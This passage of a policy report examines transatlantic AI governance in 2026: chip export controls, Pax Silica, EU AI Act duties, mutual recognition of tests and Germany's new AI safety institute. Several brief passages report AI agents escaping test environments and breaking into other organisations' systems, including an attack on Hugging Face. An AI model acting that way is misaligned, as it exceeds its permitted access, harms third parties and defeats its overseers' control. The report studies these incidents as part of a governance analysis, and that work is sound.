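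The arrangement was slow, with the first new Dutch controls coming just over seven months after the agreement of January 2023. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, although ASML said it was mainly filling older orders. The controls also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to develop their own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

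American pressure over export controls also caused resentment. The Atlantic Council notes that Washington pressed the Dutch to stop exports of high-end machines despite ASML's opposition, then tried to get European governments to control components as well, which would have affected Zeiss, Trumpf and the chemical producer BASF. The Council adds that nobody can be sure whether American export controls serve national security, industrial policy or revenue.

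In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and announced that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The Elcano Royal Institute sees this as a "moving gap" policy, under which China may buy a generation of chips once the United States has moved on to the next. Controlling chipmaking machines more strictly than chips has some logic, since a chip soon becomes outdated while a lithography machine can make new chips for decades. But the Dutch government would find it hard to explain to ASML why it must give up Chinese customers while Nvidia regains them.

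European governments also bear the risk of Chinese retaliation. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The Atlantic Council considers older chips like these a promising area for transatlantic cooperation because both sides' industries need protection from cheap Chinese supply. Such cooperation may well be promising, but it would do little to reduce the risks of frontier models.

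### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its "AI diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. It divided countries into three tiers. Ten EU members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, were among the close allies with few restrictions. The other 17 EU members were in a middle tier with stricter licensing and limits on quantity. China, Russia and other adversaries faced strict controls or refusal.

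The Atlantic Council calls the US system of tiers for chip exports probably the lowest point in transatlantic relations on AI. The tiers supposedly reflected how well each country could prevent smuggling to places like China or Russia. Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states were all in the middle tier, despite their strong support for many American security initiatives.

Under the limits, a middle-tier country could by default have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100 chips through 2027. The European Commission wants each of its planned AI Gigafactories to have around 100,000 advanced chips, so a single one in Poland would have exceeded the national limit twofold and required a special authorisation for its operator. A French cloud company with the general authorisation for firms from top-tier countries could have placed at most 7% of its AI computing power in Portugal. EU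 leaders feared that such rules would undermine the single market and its free movement of goods and services.

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most of its requirements would have applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and said little about the harm to allies. The rule was not formally removed until November 2026.

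### What applies to European buyers

With the diffusion rule gone, a company in Warsaw, like one in Berlin, generally doesn't need a US licence to buy advanced AI chips for its own data centre. A Chinese cloud provider does need one for a data centre in Frankfurt, because the US rules also depend on where the buyer's parent company has its headquarters. A European company also needs US permission to resell its chips to China, and may need a licence from its own government.

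Renting out chips has become riskier. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, the American rule of November 2026 restricts remote access to advanced chips through data centres abroad. A German operator with Chinese customers, for example, now has to find out who is behind each account. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export rules, even outside the United States.

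European buyers have no guarantee that this relative freedom will last. In the trade framework of August 2025, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place. BIS can also restrict exports by letter, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022 and 2025 and later with Anthropic's models.

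### Europe joins Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to make AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, less dependent on China. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads it, calls it "an economic security architecture" in New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel were among the early signatories. The Netherlands was not among them, according to Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, although ASML made it the most important European country for the project.

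The founding declaration is not binding and created no new controls. The Elcano Royal Institute reads it as a signal that the United States ranks allies, which help build the technology and get priority in a crisis, above "clients", which may buy chips on terms set by Washington.

The EU took half a year to join Pax Silica. Paulic's *France requests more time* reports that the Commission needed the member states' approval even for a non-binding text, and that their representatives failed to give it on 27 March 2026. France feared that the initiative would mainly serve American economic interests. It later disputed reports that it alone had held up the approval, but The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* reports that France also portrayed the partnership as an attempt to colonise Europe.

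Sweden joined Pax Silica in March and Finland in April, before the EU did. At a meeting in Washington on 23 June, Helberg announced that the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined, bringing the number of members to 24, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026). The Next Web and the Atlantic Council both list Greece among the earlier signatories, so the date it joined is uncertain. Before the EU joined, the Atlantic Council had suggested that a "club" of democracies including the EU could do more on economic security. Pax Silica now has the members for such a club, but they do not yet have a common policy.

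The new members joined for different reasons. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, expected economic opportunities and a stronger trading position. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) argues that international cooperation will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". Helberg presented Pax Silica as an alternative to approaches that stress digital sovereignty. In Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026), Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, welcomed the accession and the trade framework together. These differing statements could lead to later disputes over what Europe agreed to.

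### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten Pax Silica members signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. The United Kingdom was the only European signatory. The others were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

The declaration's signatories want to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure", according to the full text in Tulsa Today. Sensitive technologies include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and digital platforms. The text also provides for working groups, and the State Department has proposed five, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply-chain cooperation, secure supply-chain hubs, and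 "SI security and resilience", where SI stands for "super intelligence".

Several EU countries had objected days earlier to vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). A footnote in the final text addresses the objection to the word by noting that for some participants "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence". Trump's September order defines the term the same way. Bello (2026) objects in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that if every AI system is already "super intelligent", the word can no longer mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. The working group on SI security would have this problem if it wanted to set stricter rules for the most capable models.

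Anews, citing the Financial Times, reported that Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week. None appears to have announced a signature by early December, and The Standard still reported ten signatories in the week after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. Germany and the EU belong to Pax Silica but appear not to have endorsed its new programme yet.

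The programme still has little substance. According to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), participants discussed what the groups could deliver over six months, so the first results might come around May 2027. Its funding is also uncertain. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put 250 million dollars into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of it Congress had provided or the department had spent.

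### How much this reduces AI risk

Supply-chain controls can limit who has enough computing power to train or run dangerous models, but only if few chips are diverted. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. If American companies sold a million H100s to allied countries, smugglers would need to divert only 1% of them to supply 10,000. The strongest current models take far more computation, so controls are better at keeping an adversary behind than at denying it capable AI altogether.

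Pax Silica's most concrete tool against diversion is a proposed cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, which would start in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically and compare manifests with customs declarations, so inspectors could focus on suspicious cargo. The State Department offered up to $50 million for it, but Bureaucracy Times had found no sign of an award by 17 November. European governments would want to know who could see their companies' shipping data and how a company could correct an error that had denied it faster processing.

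The same records could later help to verify an international agreement on AI. To find out whether a state is secretly training a very large model, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Sales and customs records would give them a starting list, and they could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Frankfurt sends a request to a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

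Inspectors cannot tell what a chip is computing from its location alone. They would also need logs, measurements of power use or access to the data centre, and the San Francisco Declaration provides for none of these. Nor does it mention tests of models, loss of control or incident reports. The Paris declaration, which Government.nl published five days earlier, is about such risks. None of the six states that reportedly signed it also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

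Supply-chain controls would also have done nothing to prevent the worst known incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from an American company's own systems, using chips that had not been smuggled.

There is still a good case for starting safety work in Pax Silica. The Trump administration created it and wants it to succeed, whereas it rejected France's G7 group and stayed out of the Paris declaration. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU are already members. Export authorities can refuse licences and prosecute smugglers, while CAISI and its European counterparts mostly depend on companies' goodwill. The Pax Silica declaration's definition of sensitive technologies is also broad enough to cover model weights. At the San Francisco meeting, the Emirati delegate discussed "end-to-end security for superintelligence models" with the president of the security company CrowdStrike.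 A working group on this subject could develop common standards for protecting weights in data centres, which would help against theft whether or not governments called it safety work.

Critics quoted by The Next Web say Pax Silica locks Europe into a set of technologies defined by the United States and into American export controls. The Elcano Royal Institute says Washington prefers to deal with European countries one by one because a fragmented Europe has less bargaining power. At a meeting in Paris, Ursula von der Leyen complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. ASML and Mistral announced plans at the meeting to build computing infrastructure in Europe, while BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML plan centres for designing high-performance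 chips.

Even location checks could increase European dependence on the United States. If an American company runs the servers that check chips' locations, European operators may fear that the US government could use the same connection to switch the chips off. Nvidia has argued against building kill switches into chips. A European authority could run the servers for chips in Europe and report only missing chips to American officials, but those officials would have to trust its reports.

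Other members of Pax Silica work with China as well as the United States. The Standard reports that Australia and Singapore agreed to or discussed AI cooperation with China within days of signing in San Francisco, and that Kazakhstan belongs to both Pax Silica and a rival Chinese-led organisation. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70%, so no member can cut ties with China quickly.

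The declarations bind nobody, so the critics' fear of lock-in seems overstated for them. Europe depends on American chips because it has no comparable ones of its own, and it would depend on them outside Pax Silica too. The working groups are the greater danger. If they draft common export rules while Germany and the Commission stay away, Europeans may later have to accept or reject rules they had no part in writing, much as the Dutch did with the American controls of 2022.

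## Different rules, and whether each side can accept the other's tests

A company that trains a frontier model in San Francisco and sells access to it in New York, London and Berlin faces several sets of rules. The EU imposes legal duties and can fine the company. The US government has asked for voluntary promises, some American states require disclosures, and Britain has no general AI statute. If the EU's AI Office could rely on a test the company had already done for an American authority, the company would save money and the office could use its few experts on questions nobody had examined.

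### What one developer owes in each place

The table shows the main rules for a large developer in early December 2026. California stands in it for the American states.

| | EU: AI Act and code of practice | US government: White House Accord (voluntary) | California: SB 53 | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and report to the AI Office | Monitor the model's capabilities and alignment internally | Publish a safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | No duty specific to AI |
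| Outside audit | Required by the code, with exceptions | An independent auditor or evaluator | None, but the company must disclose how far outsiders took part | None; UK AISI tests by agreement |
| Incident report | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | None | Critical safety incidents, to the Office of Emergency Services | No duty specific to AI |
| Cybersecurity | Protect the model and its hardware | Keep models from hacking other systems | Describe how the company protects unreleased weights | No duty specific to AI |
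| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Up to $1 million per violation | None specific to AI |

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the European duties. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of the most advanced models must address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

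The code of practice explains how to do this. A developer that signs it writes a framework stating which risks it would accept, tests each new model against that framework, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same duties under the act.

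Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The act itself requires developers to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it. The requirement for outside testing comes from the code, which makes exceptions, for example when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

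A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 3% of their turnover would be less. The act's higher ceiling of 7% or €35 million covers banned practices, such as the apps for making fake nude images in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and not the duties of model developers. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That would probably hurt a company with many European customers more than the fine.

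The US government's closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company promised to monitor its own models, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the wording, including a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

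The accord names no common auditor and no test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and decide what the auditor examines, and the four commitments do not include publishing the result or sending it to the government. Trump called the text "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". This is accurate, but an outside auditor who reports directly to the board could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. The signatories accepted that lawmakers might later turn the commitments into law.

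### The states and the federal attempt to override them

California's SB 53 is binding, but mostly requires a company to publish a description of what it does. Its full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also has a frontier-model law, SB 315.

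The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy instead of separate state laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to the German Marshall Fund, the task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal rules override it, or that it violates the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. Many legal experts doubt that the order can override state laws, because only Congress has that power. The White House (2026) has also proposed a national policy framework for AI, which had not become law by July.

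European officials should watch the First Amendment argument most closely. If a court agreed that a state could not force a developer to describe the risks of its models, the developer might still publish a safety report, but it could leave out anything it chose. The AI Office would then have little reason to rely on that report.

### The Commission's first requests

The Commission began using its new powers within weeks of 2 August 2026, but accounts differ on when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, and other reports give 1 September. The Commission may have sent the requests in batches.

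The Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright because they had not published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. It separately asked developers of some of the most advanced models, which it did not name, about safety, security, external testing and how they monitor models already on the market. A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can face the maximum fine for that alone, according to Mondaq.

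After the summer's agent incidents, a Commission spokesman said in September that it was high time developers got their most advanced models under control, and that the Commission was building its own secure test environments. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had happened in Europe. She confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the office, but said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

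Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who said the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though it might wait until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The act exempts some research activities, but the same people said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

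Such a case would show whether the AI Office can establish what happened inside an American company's test environment. If the office has to rely on the company's own logs and explanations, an independent American evaluator's report on the same incident could be very useful.

### The trade dispute

The American government has long complained that EU digital rules burden American companies. On 25 August 2025, four days after the two sides published their trade framework, Trump threatened new tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December, after the EU fined the social network X, the US Trade Representative's office named European companies, including Mistral, SAP, Siemens and Spotify, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States.

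Those threats concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on online platforms more than the AI Act. But a large fine against OpenAI or Anthropic could easily bring the act into the same dispute, and Bloomberg expects that formal proceedings could raise tensions. The complaint has some basis, since American companies build most of the models above the EU's threshold and so bear most of the cost. But the threshold does not depend on nationality, and Mistral and Chinese developers have to follow the same rules if they sell such models in the EU. The two companies that Bloomberg expects the Commission to investigate are American, but their agents also broke into other organisations' systems.

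The EU could retaliate too. In June 2026 the Council adopted two regulations that cut tariffs on American goods under the trade framework, according to EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026). The Commission can suspend those cuts if the United States breaks its commitments or discriminates against European companies, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cuts tariffs on US lobsters and goods but embeds strict safeguards*. It can also suspend concessions on steel and aluminium if the United States still imposes tariffs above 15% on certain European metal products at the end of 2026. A dispute over an AI fine in January could therefore coincide with one over steel.

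In September 2026, Michael Kratsios launched the "Carolina Principles" at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. The principles urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. Virkkunen replied that the United States was reaching similar protections through courts and state laws. *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that "the differences are not so big when we look at it in practice". She argued that Europe regulates in advance, while American rules often come from court cases, and that the states already have hundreds of rules.

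To support Virkkunen's argument, Stan cites an August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed with 51 attorneys general to block teenagers from Instagram and Facebook overnight and limit them to two hours a day. American courts can evidently produce something that looks like regulation. The comparison is weaker for frontier models, because a lawsuit normally follows the harm, which is too late when the harm involves a pathogen, and a settlement does not produce a test report that the AI Office could use. State laws support Virkkunen's argument better, but the Trump administration is trying to remove them.

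### How mutual recognition works

Mutual recognition lets governments keep different rules without repeating each other's tests. The two sides first agree which products and requirements the arrangement covers, for instance wireless routers and a limit on the radio interference they may cause. An American authority then accredits laboratories in the United States that are competent to test against the European limit. One of these laboratories can test a router made in Texas for sale in Germany and issue a certificate, which German authorities accept as they would one from a German laboratory. A European laboratory can do the same for routers going to the United States.

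Each government can then check the other's laboratories by reviewing their accreditation, visiting them or repeating some of their tests. If a laboratory turns out to be careless, the importing side challenges it and can stop accepting its certificates. If the whole arrangement stops working, either side can suspend it for that type of product. Both also keep the right to take a dangerous router off the market, even if it has been certified.

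Test results for frontier models are harder to check because there are so few models. Suppose a laboratory gets one result in ten wrong, independently each time. Inspectors who repeat 20 randomly chosen router tests have an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰). If a developer releases three models a year and the inspectors repeat one test on each, their chance is only 27% (1 − 0.9³). To improve those odds, they would have to repeat many tests on the same model, which takes more time and requires much more access than a developer normally grants.

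Recognition can be one-sided. Britain still accepts the EU's CE mark on most goods, although the EU stopped accepting certificates from British assessment bodies after Brexit. California's SB 53 also allows limited recognition. The state's Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict, but it cannot do the same for a European rule.

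### What happened to the 1998 agreement

The United States and the European Community signed a mutual recognition agreement in May 1998. It took effect that December, with separate annexes for six sectors, and the results varied widely by sector.

| Sector | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked | Measurable limits and willing regulators |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (radio interference) | Worked | Measurable limits and willing regulators |
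| Recreational boats | Worked on a small scale | Technical rules that an assessor could check on the boat |
| Electrical safety | Failed | The American agency would not give up its own approval of laboratories |
| Medical devices | Never worked fully | Too little confidence in each other's assessors |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then worked after 2017 | The FDA first had to assess every national inspectorate |

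Telecommunications and radio interference were good candidates for accepting each other's tests. A laboratory measures a device's emissions in a shielded room, and another laboratory with the same equipment should get nearly the same figure. International committees had already done much of the work on measurement methods. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, was also moving to private certification bodies, so accepting European ones fitted its plans.

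The electrical safety annex failed mostly because the two sides disagreed over who had the final say in approving laboratories. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which had its own approval programme, insisted on judging each European laboratory itself, while the Europeans expected it to trust the authorities that had designated them. The annex also offered American laboratories less, because manufacturers in Europe could declare many electrical products safe without an outside laboratory, so American laboratories had little to certify there. The EU suspended the annex a few years later.

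Under the medical device annex, the FDA, a government agency, had to rely on private European assessors that manufacturers hired and paid. The two sides planned a period of joint training and trial assessments, but it never produced enough confidence for the annex to operate as intended.

The annex on medicine factories stalled in the same way at first. An inspector in a factory has to judge whether staff follow their procedures and whether the records are honest, so the FDA wanted to know how good each country's inspectors were. The two sides made little progress until they began to observe and audit each other's inspections in the 2010s. They signed a new annex in 2017, and by July 2019 the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all EU members for human medicines, 21 years after the original agreement.

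Attempts to extend recognition to other products have also been slow. In January 2019, the Commission asked the member states for permission to negotiate a wider agreement with the United States on conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the rules. The request came after a meeting between Trump and the Commission's president the previous summer, according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2019). The Council approved the request that April, but the two sides do not seem to have reached an agreement.

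Testing a frontier model is closer to inspecting a medicine factory than to measuring a router's emissions, because somebody has to judge what the results mean. The joint British and American tests showed that two competent institutes can get different scores from the same model. An AI agreement might take less than 21 years, since the institutes already work together, but each side would probably need to observe the other's work with the same patience before relying on it.

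### Why Article 39 does not help

Under Article 39 of the AI Act, the EU may let a conformity assessment body from another country do the work of a European "notified body", an organisation authorised to check products before they go on sale. The EU must first have an agreement with that country, and the foreign body must meet the act's requirements for notified bodies or an equivalent standard.

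Article 39 belongs to the part of the act on high-risk AI systems, which covers particular uses of AI, such as remote biometric identification or systems built into medical devices. For some of these, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body before it can sell. An American laboratory could in principle issue that certificate under Article 39. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and, for systems built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. American laboratories will have little to do until then, even for high-risk systems.

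The EU AI Act covers frontier models in a separate chapter, which has no certificates or notified bodies. Developers assess their own models, bring in outside evaluators where the code of practice requires them, and answer to the AI Office, which can test models but does not certify them as safe. An American evaluator therefore has no official European task to take over. EU lawmakers could change this only by amending the act or giving certain outside evaluations a defined legal effect.

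Even without such a change, the AI Office can treat American tests as evidence. The code does not require external evaluators to be European, so a developer can include an American evaluator's results in its report to the office, which can ask questions about them and disagree. Accepting a test as proof would be a much larger step, because the office would then have to treat the matter as settled unless it found a specific reason for doubt.

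### A Californian report in Brussels

Suppose a developer in San Francisco is about to release a new model. It has published its safety framework and a report on the model to meet California's rules. It offers both documents to the EU's AI Office and asks whether it must write anything else.

Much of the material a company prepares for one side would also be useful to the other. California requires the company's framework to explain how it identifies catastrophic risks, when it considers a capability dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it protects unreleased weights. The EU code asks for similar explanations. Results from testing whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon are equally informative to regulators in California and the EU. An outside evaluator's full report on such a test would be even more useful, and so would an auditor's report made under the White House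 Accord, if the company were willing to share it.

Other parts would fall short. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only very large harms, so the company might not have examined whether the model could manipulate voters or threaten fundamental rights on a smaller scale. The public version may also omit trade secrets and security details that the AI Office would need to judge whether a safeguard works. The Californian report summarises the company's assessments, but a company following the code must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and explain how it will monitor the model after release. The company would also still have to meet its duties on copyright and training data.

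An agreement could close most of these gaps with a common core report and a European supplement. The core would cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the security of model weights. The supplement would cover manipulation, fundamental rights and the remaining European duties. Both authorities would need to receive the unredacted core, under confidentiality arrangements like those Article 78 requires. The core would also have to identify the exact model version tested, because a test of a version without a browser is weak evidence of how a version with one behaves.

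The agreement would then have to name the evaluators whose results both sides accept, and set rules on their independence and who pays them. The AI Office would presumably insist on the right to repeat a test, demand more information or reject a result. A sensible compromise would be for it to assume by default that an approved evaluator's results are correct, and to explain its reasons whenever it asked for a new test.

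The harder problem is finding an American partner. California collects the reports but cannot conclude a treaty. The federal government can conclude one, but it has no such reporting requirement and opposes state laws of this kind. It would have to ask the EU to recognise reports required by a law that the federal government's own task force might challenge. The administration might find it easier to offer CAISI's tests or audits under the accord, but the Commission would then ask why it should rely on audits that no American law requires.

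The United States has no federal test that a European certificate could replace, so it could not offer equivalent recognition in return. The benefit would go almost entirely to developers selling in Europe, most of them American. That might appeal to the US government, but the Commission would have less reason to agree unless it got something else, such as earlier access to models or fuller incident reports.

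A developer can write the more demanding European report first and draw the Californian documents from it, without waiting for governments to settle this. That would avoid much duplicate writing, but two authorities could still reach different conclusions about the same facts.

### The cybersecurity recognition talks

The United States and the EU have recently promised to negotiate only one recognition agreement, on cybersecurity, in their trade framework of August 2025. Ten months later, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE was still urging them to turn that promise into a first set of practical measures in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026). It proposed starting with product security, where each side would accept the results of the other's competent assessment bodies for agreed requirements. Neither side appears to have announced a finished text by early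 December 2026.

According to Recital 105 of the EU Cybersecurity Act, the EU may conclude recognition agreements on its cybersecurity certificates, and the Commission may recommend opening talks after hearing from ENISA and a group of national certification authorities. Each certification scheme should state its conditions for recognition, so the United States and the EU would probably have to work through one kind of certificate at a time.

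The old imbalance over electrical safety could return. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to meet security rules from December 2027. The United States has no general law of this kind, so European laboratories would have few mandatory American tests to carry out. The European law will also let many manufacturers assess their own products, so recognition would help mainly with the more sensitive products that need an outside assessor.

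For frontier models, an agreement would be useful mostly for protecting weights. If an American assessor certified that a data centre controlled access properly and kept its software up to date, the AI Office could take that into account under the act's cybersecurity duty. The certificate would not show whether the model could attack a power grid, and rules for router security should not be expected to test for such capabilities. Using the agreement as a base for the German Marshall Fund's proposed working group still seems a reasonable way to get officials talking.

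### Common technical standards

Common standards could provide some of the benefits of mutual recognition without a treaty. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a "harmonised standard", a European standard that the EU has officially accepted for this purpose, is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. European standards bodies often adopt texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), where American experts take part. SB 53 requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national, international and industry standards. If the EU accepted an international standard for testing frontier models, a company could follow it once and cite it in both the EU and California.

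The Trump administration has fewer reasons to object to international standards than to new regulation. Companies help write standards and can normally choose whether to follow them, and Kratsios has argued that policymakers should not treat every new technology as a completely new problem. But the Commerce Department has told CAISI to work for American dominance of international AI standards. European officials may suspect that a standard written mostly by American companies would require only what those companies already do. They could refuse to give it legal effect in the EU, which would leave developers with two sets of tests again.

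Standards bodies are also slow. A committee can easily spend three years on a text, and by then every task in it may be too easy for current models. So it would make sense to standardise how evaluators report a test before standardising its content. In every report, they could state which version of the model they tested, how many attempts and how much computing power it had, whether its safeguards were on, and who paid for the test. An official in Brussels could then judge an American result without running the test again, even if the two governments still disagreed about what result was good enough.

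## What an agreement between the United States and Germany could contain

The United States and Germany do not appear to have published any agreement on AI safety or announced a regular dialogue between their testing bodies. Germany has such texts with several other countries. In 2026 its ministers agreed on statements or declarations with Britain, France and Canada. They also started a "pact" with India that builds on a digital dialogue dating from 2017, according to the digital ministry's press release *Deutschland und Indien schließen Pakt für KI* (BMDS, 2026). A memorandum with Estonia covers AI and cybersecurity in public administration (BMDS, *Deutschland und Estland schließen Innovationspartnerschaft*, 2026).

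Germany has little more than a speech on AI cooperation with the United States. In *Zu Besuch beim Atlantic Council*, Wildberger told a Washington audience that the two countries should align their strategies and deepen their dialogue on AI, standards and secure data use, but he proposed no agreement. When Germany's AI safety institute opened in August 2026, the government said it would cooperate with "European and transatlantic partners", according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026) lists France, Britain and the EU's AI Office as the partners already in talks with Germany.

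An agreement could still build on existing cooperation. American and German cybersecurity agencies have published joint guidance on AI, and for decades the two governments have had an agreement on protecting classified information. The German Marshall Fund reports that trust between American and European cyber specialists survived the June ban because of years of joint operations and intelligence sharing.

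### Germany's new institute

Germany's National Security Council, which Chancellor Merz chairs, decided on 8 June 2026 to found the institute. By then, Mythos had found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. The German government at first had no access to the model, and the BSI would say only that it was in contact with Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*.

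The institute, AISI Deutschland, opened in Berlin on 31 August. For now it is a virtual institution that draws on two existing agencies. The BSI handles security, meaning attacks and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety, meaning unintended errors, such as a medical AI overlooking a tumour. Loss of control does not fit neatly into either category, because an agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a company is both an accident and a cyberattack.

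The institute has no regulatory powers, but both agencies behind it do. The Federal Network Agency is the central national enforcer of the AI Act, and the BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, warn that this could discourage developers from voluntarily sharing information, because they might fear that the Federal Network Agency would use it to ask the European Commission to act against them. They suggest that the institute give the two agencies only general findings and nothing confidential about a particular developer. That would suit a separate institute but is hard to do while the agencies' own staff do the testing.

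The German institute's funding is also unsettled. In *AI Security Institute* (2026), the industry association Bitkom calls for at least €100 million over the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, using UK AISI, which gets £66 million a year, as its benchmark. Either sum would make the German institute much better funded than CAISI, but the government does not appear to have committed to a figure.

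Ordinary German public-sector pay may be too low to attract people who could work for OpenAI. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government, like SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A special statute lets SPRIND pay more than federal rates when it has compelling reasons, and carry over 30% of its annual federal funding. The institute would need a similar statute as well as the new legal form. In July the government said it could not yet give details of the institute's long-term structure. Until the government decides, the BSI or the ministries would have to sign an agreement on the institute's behalf.

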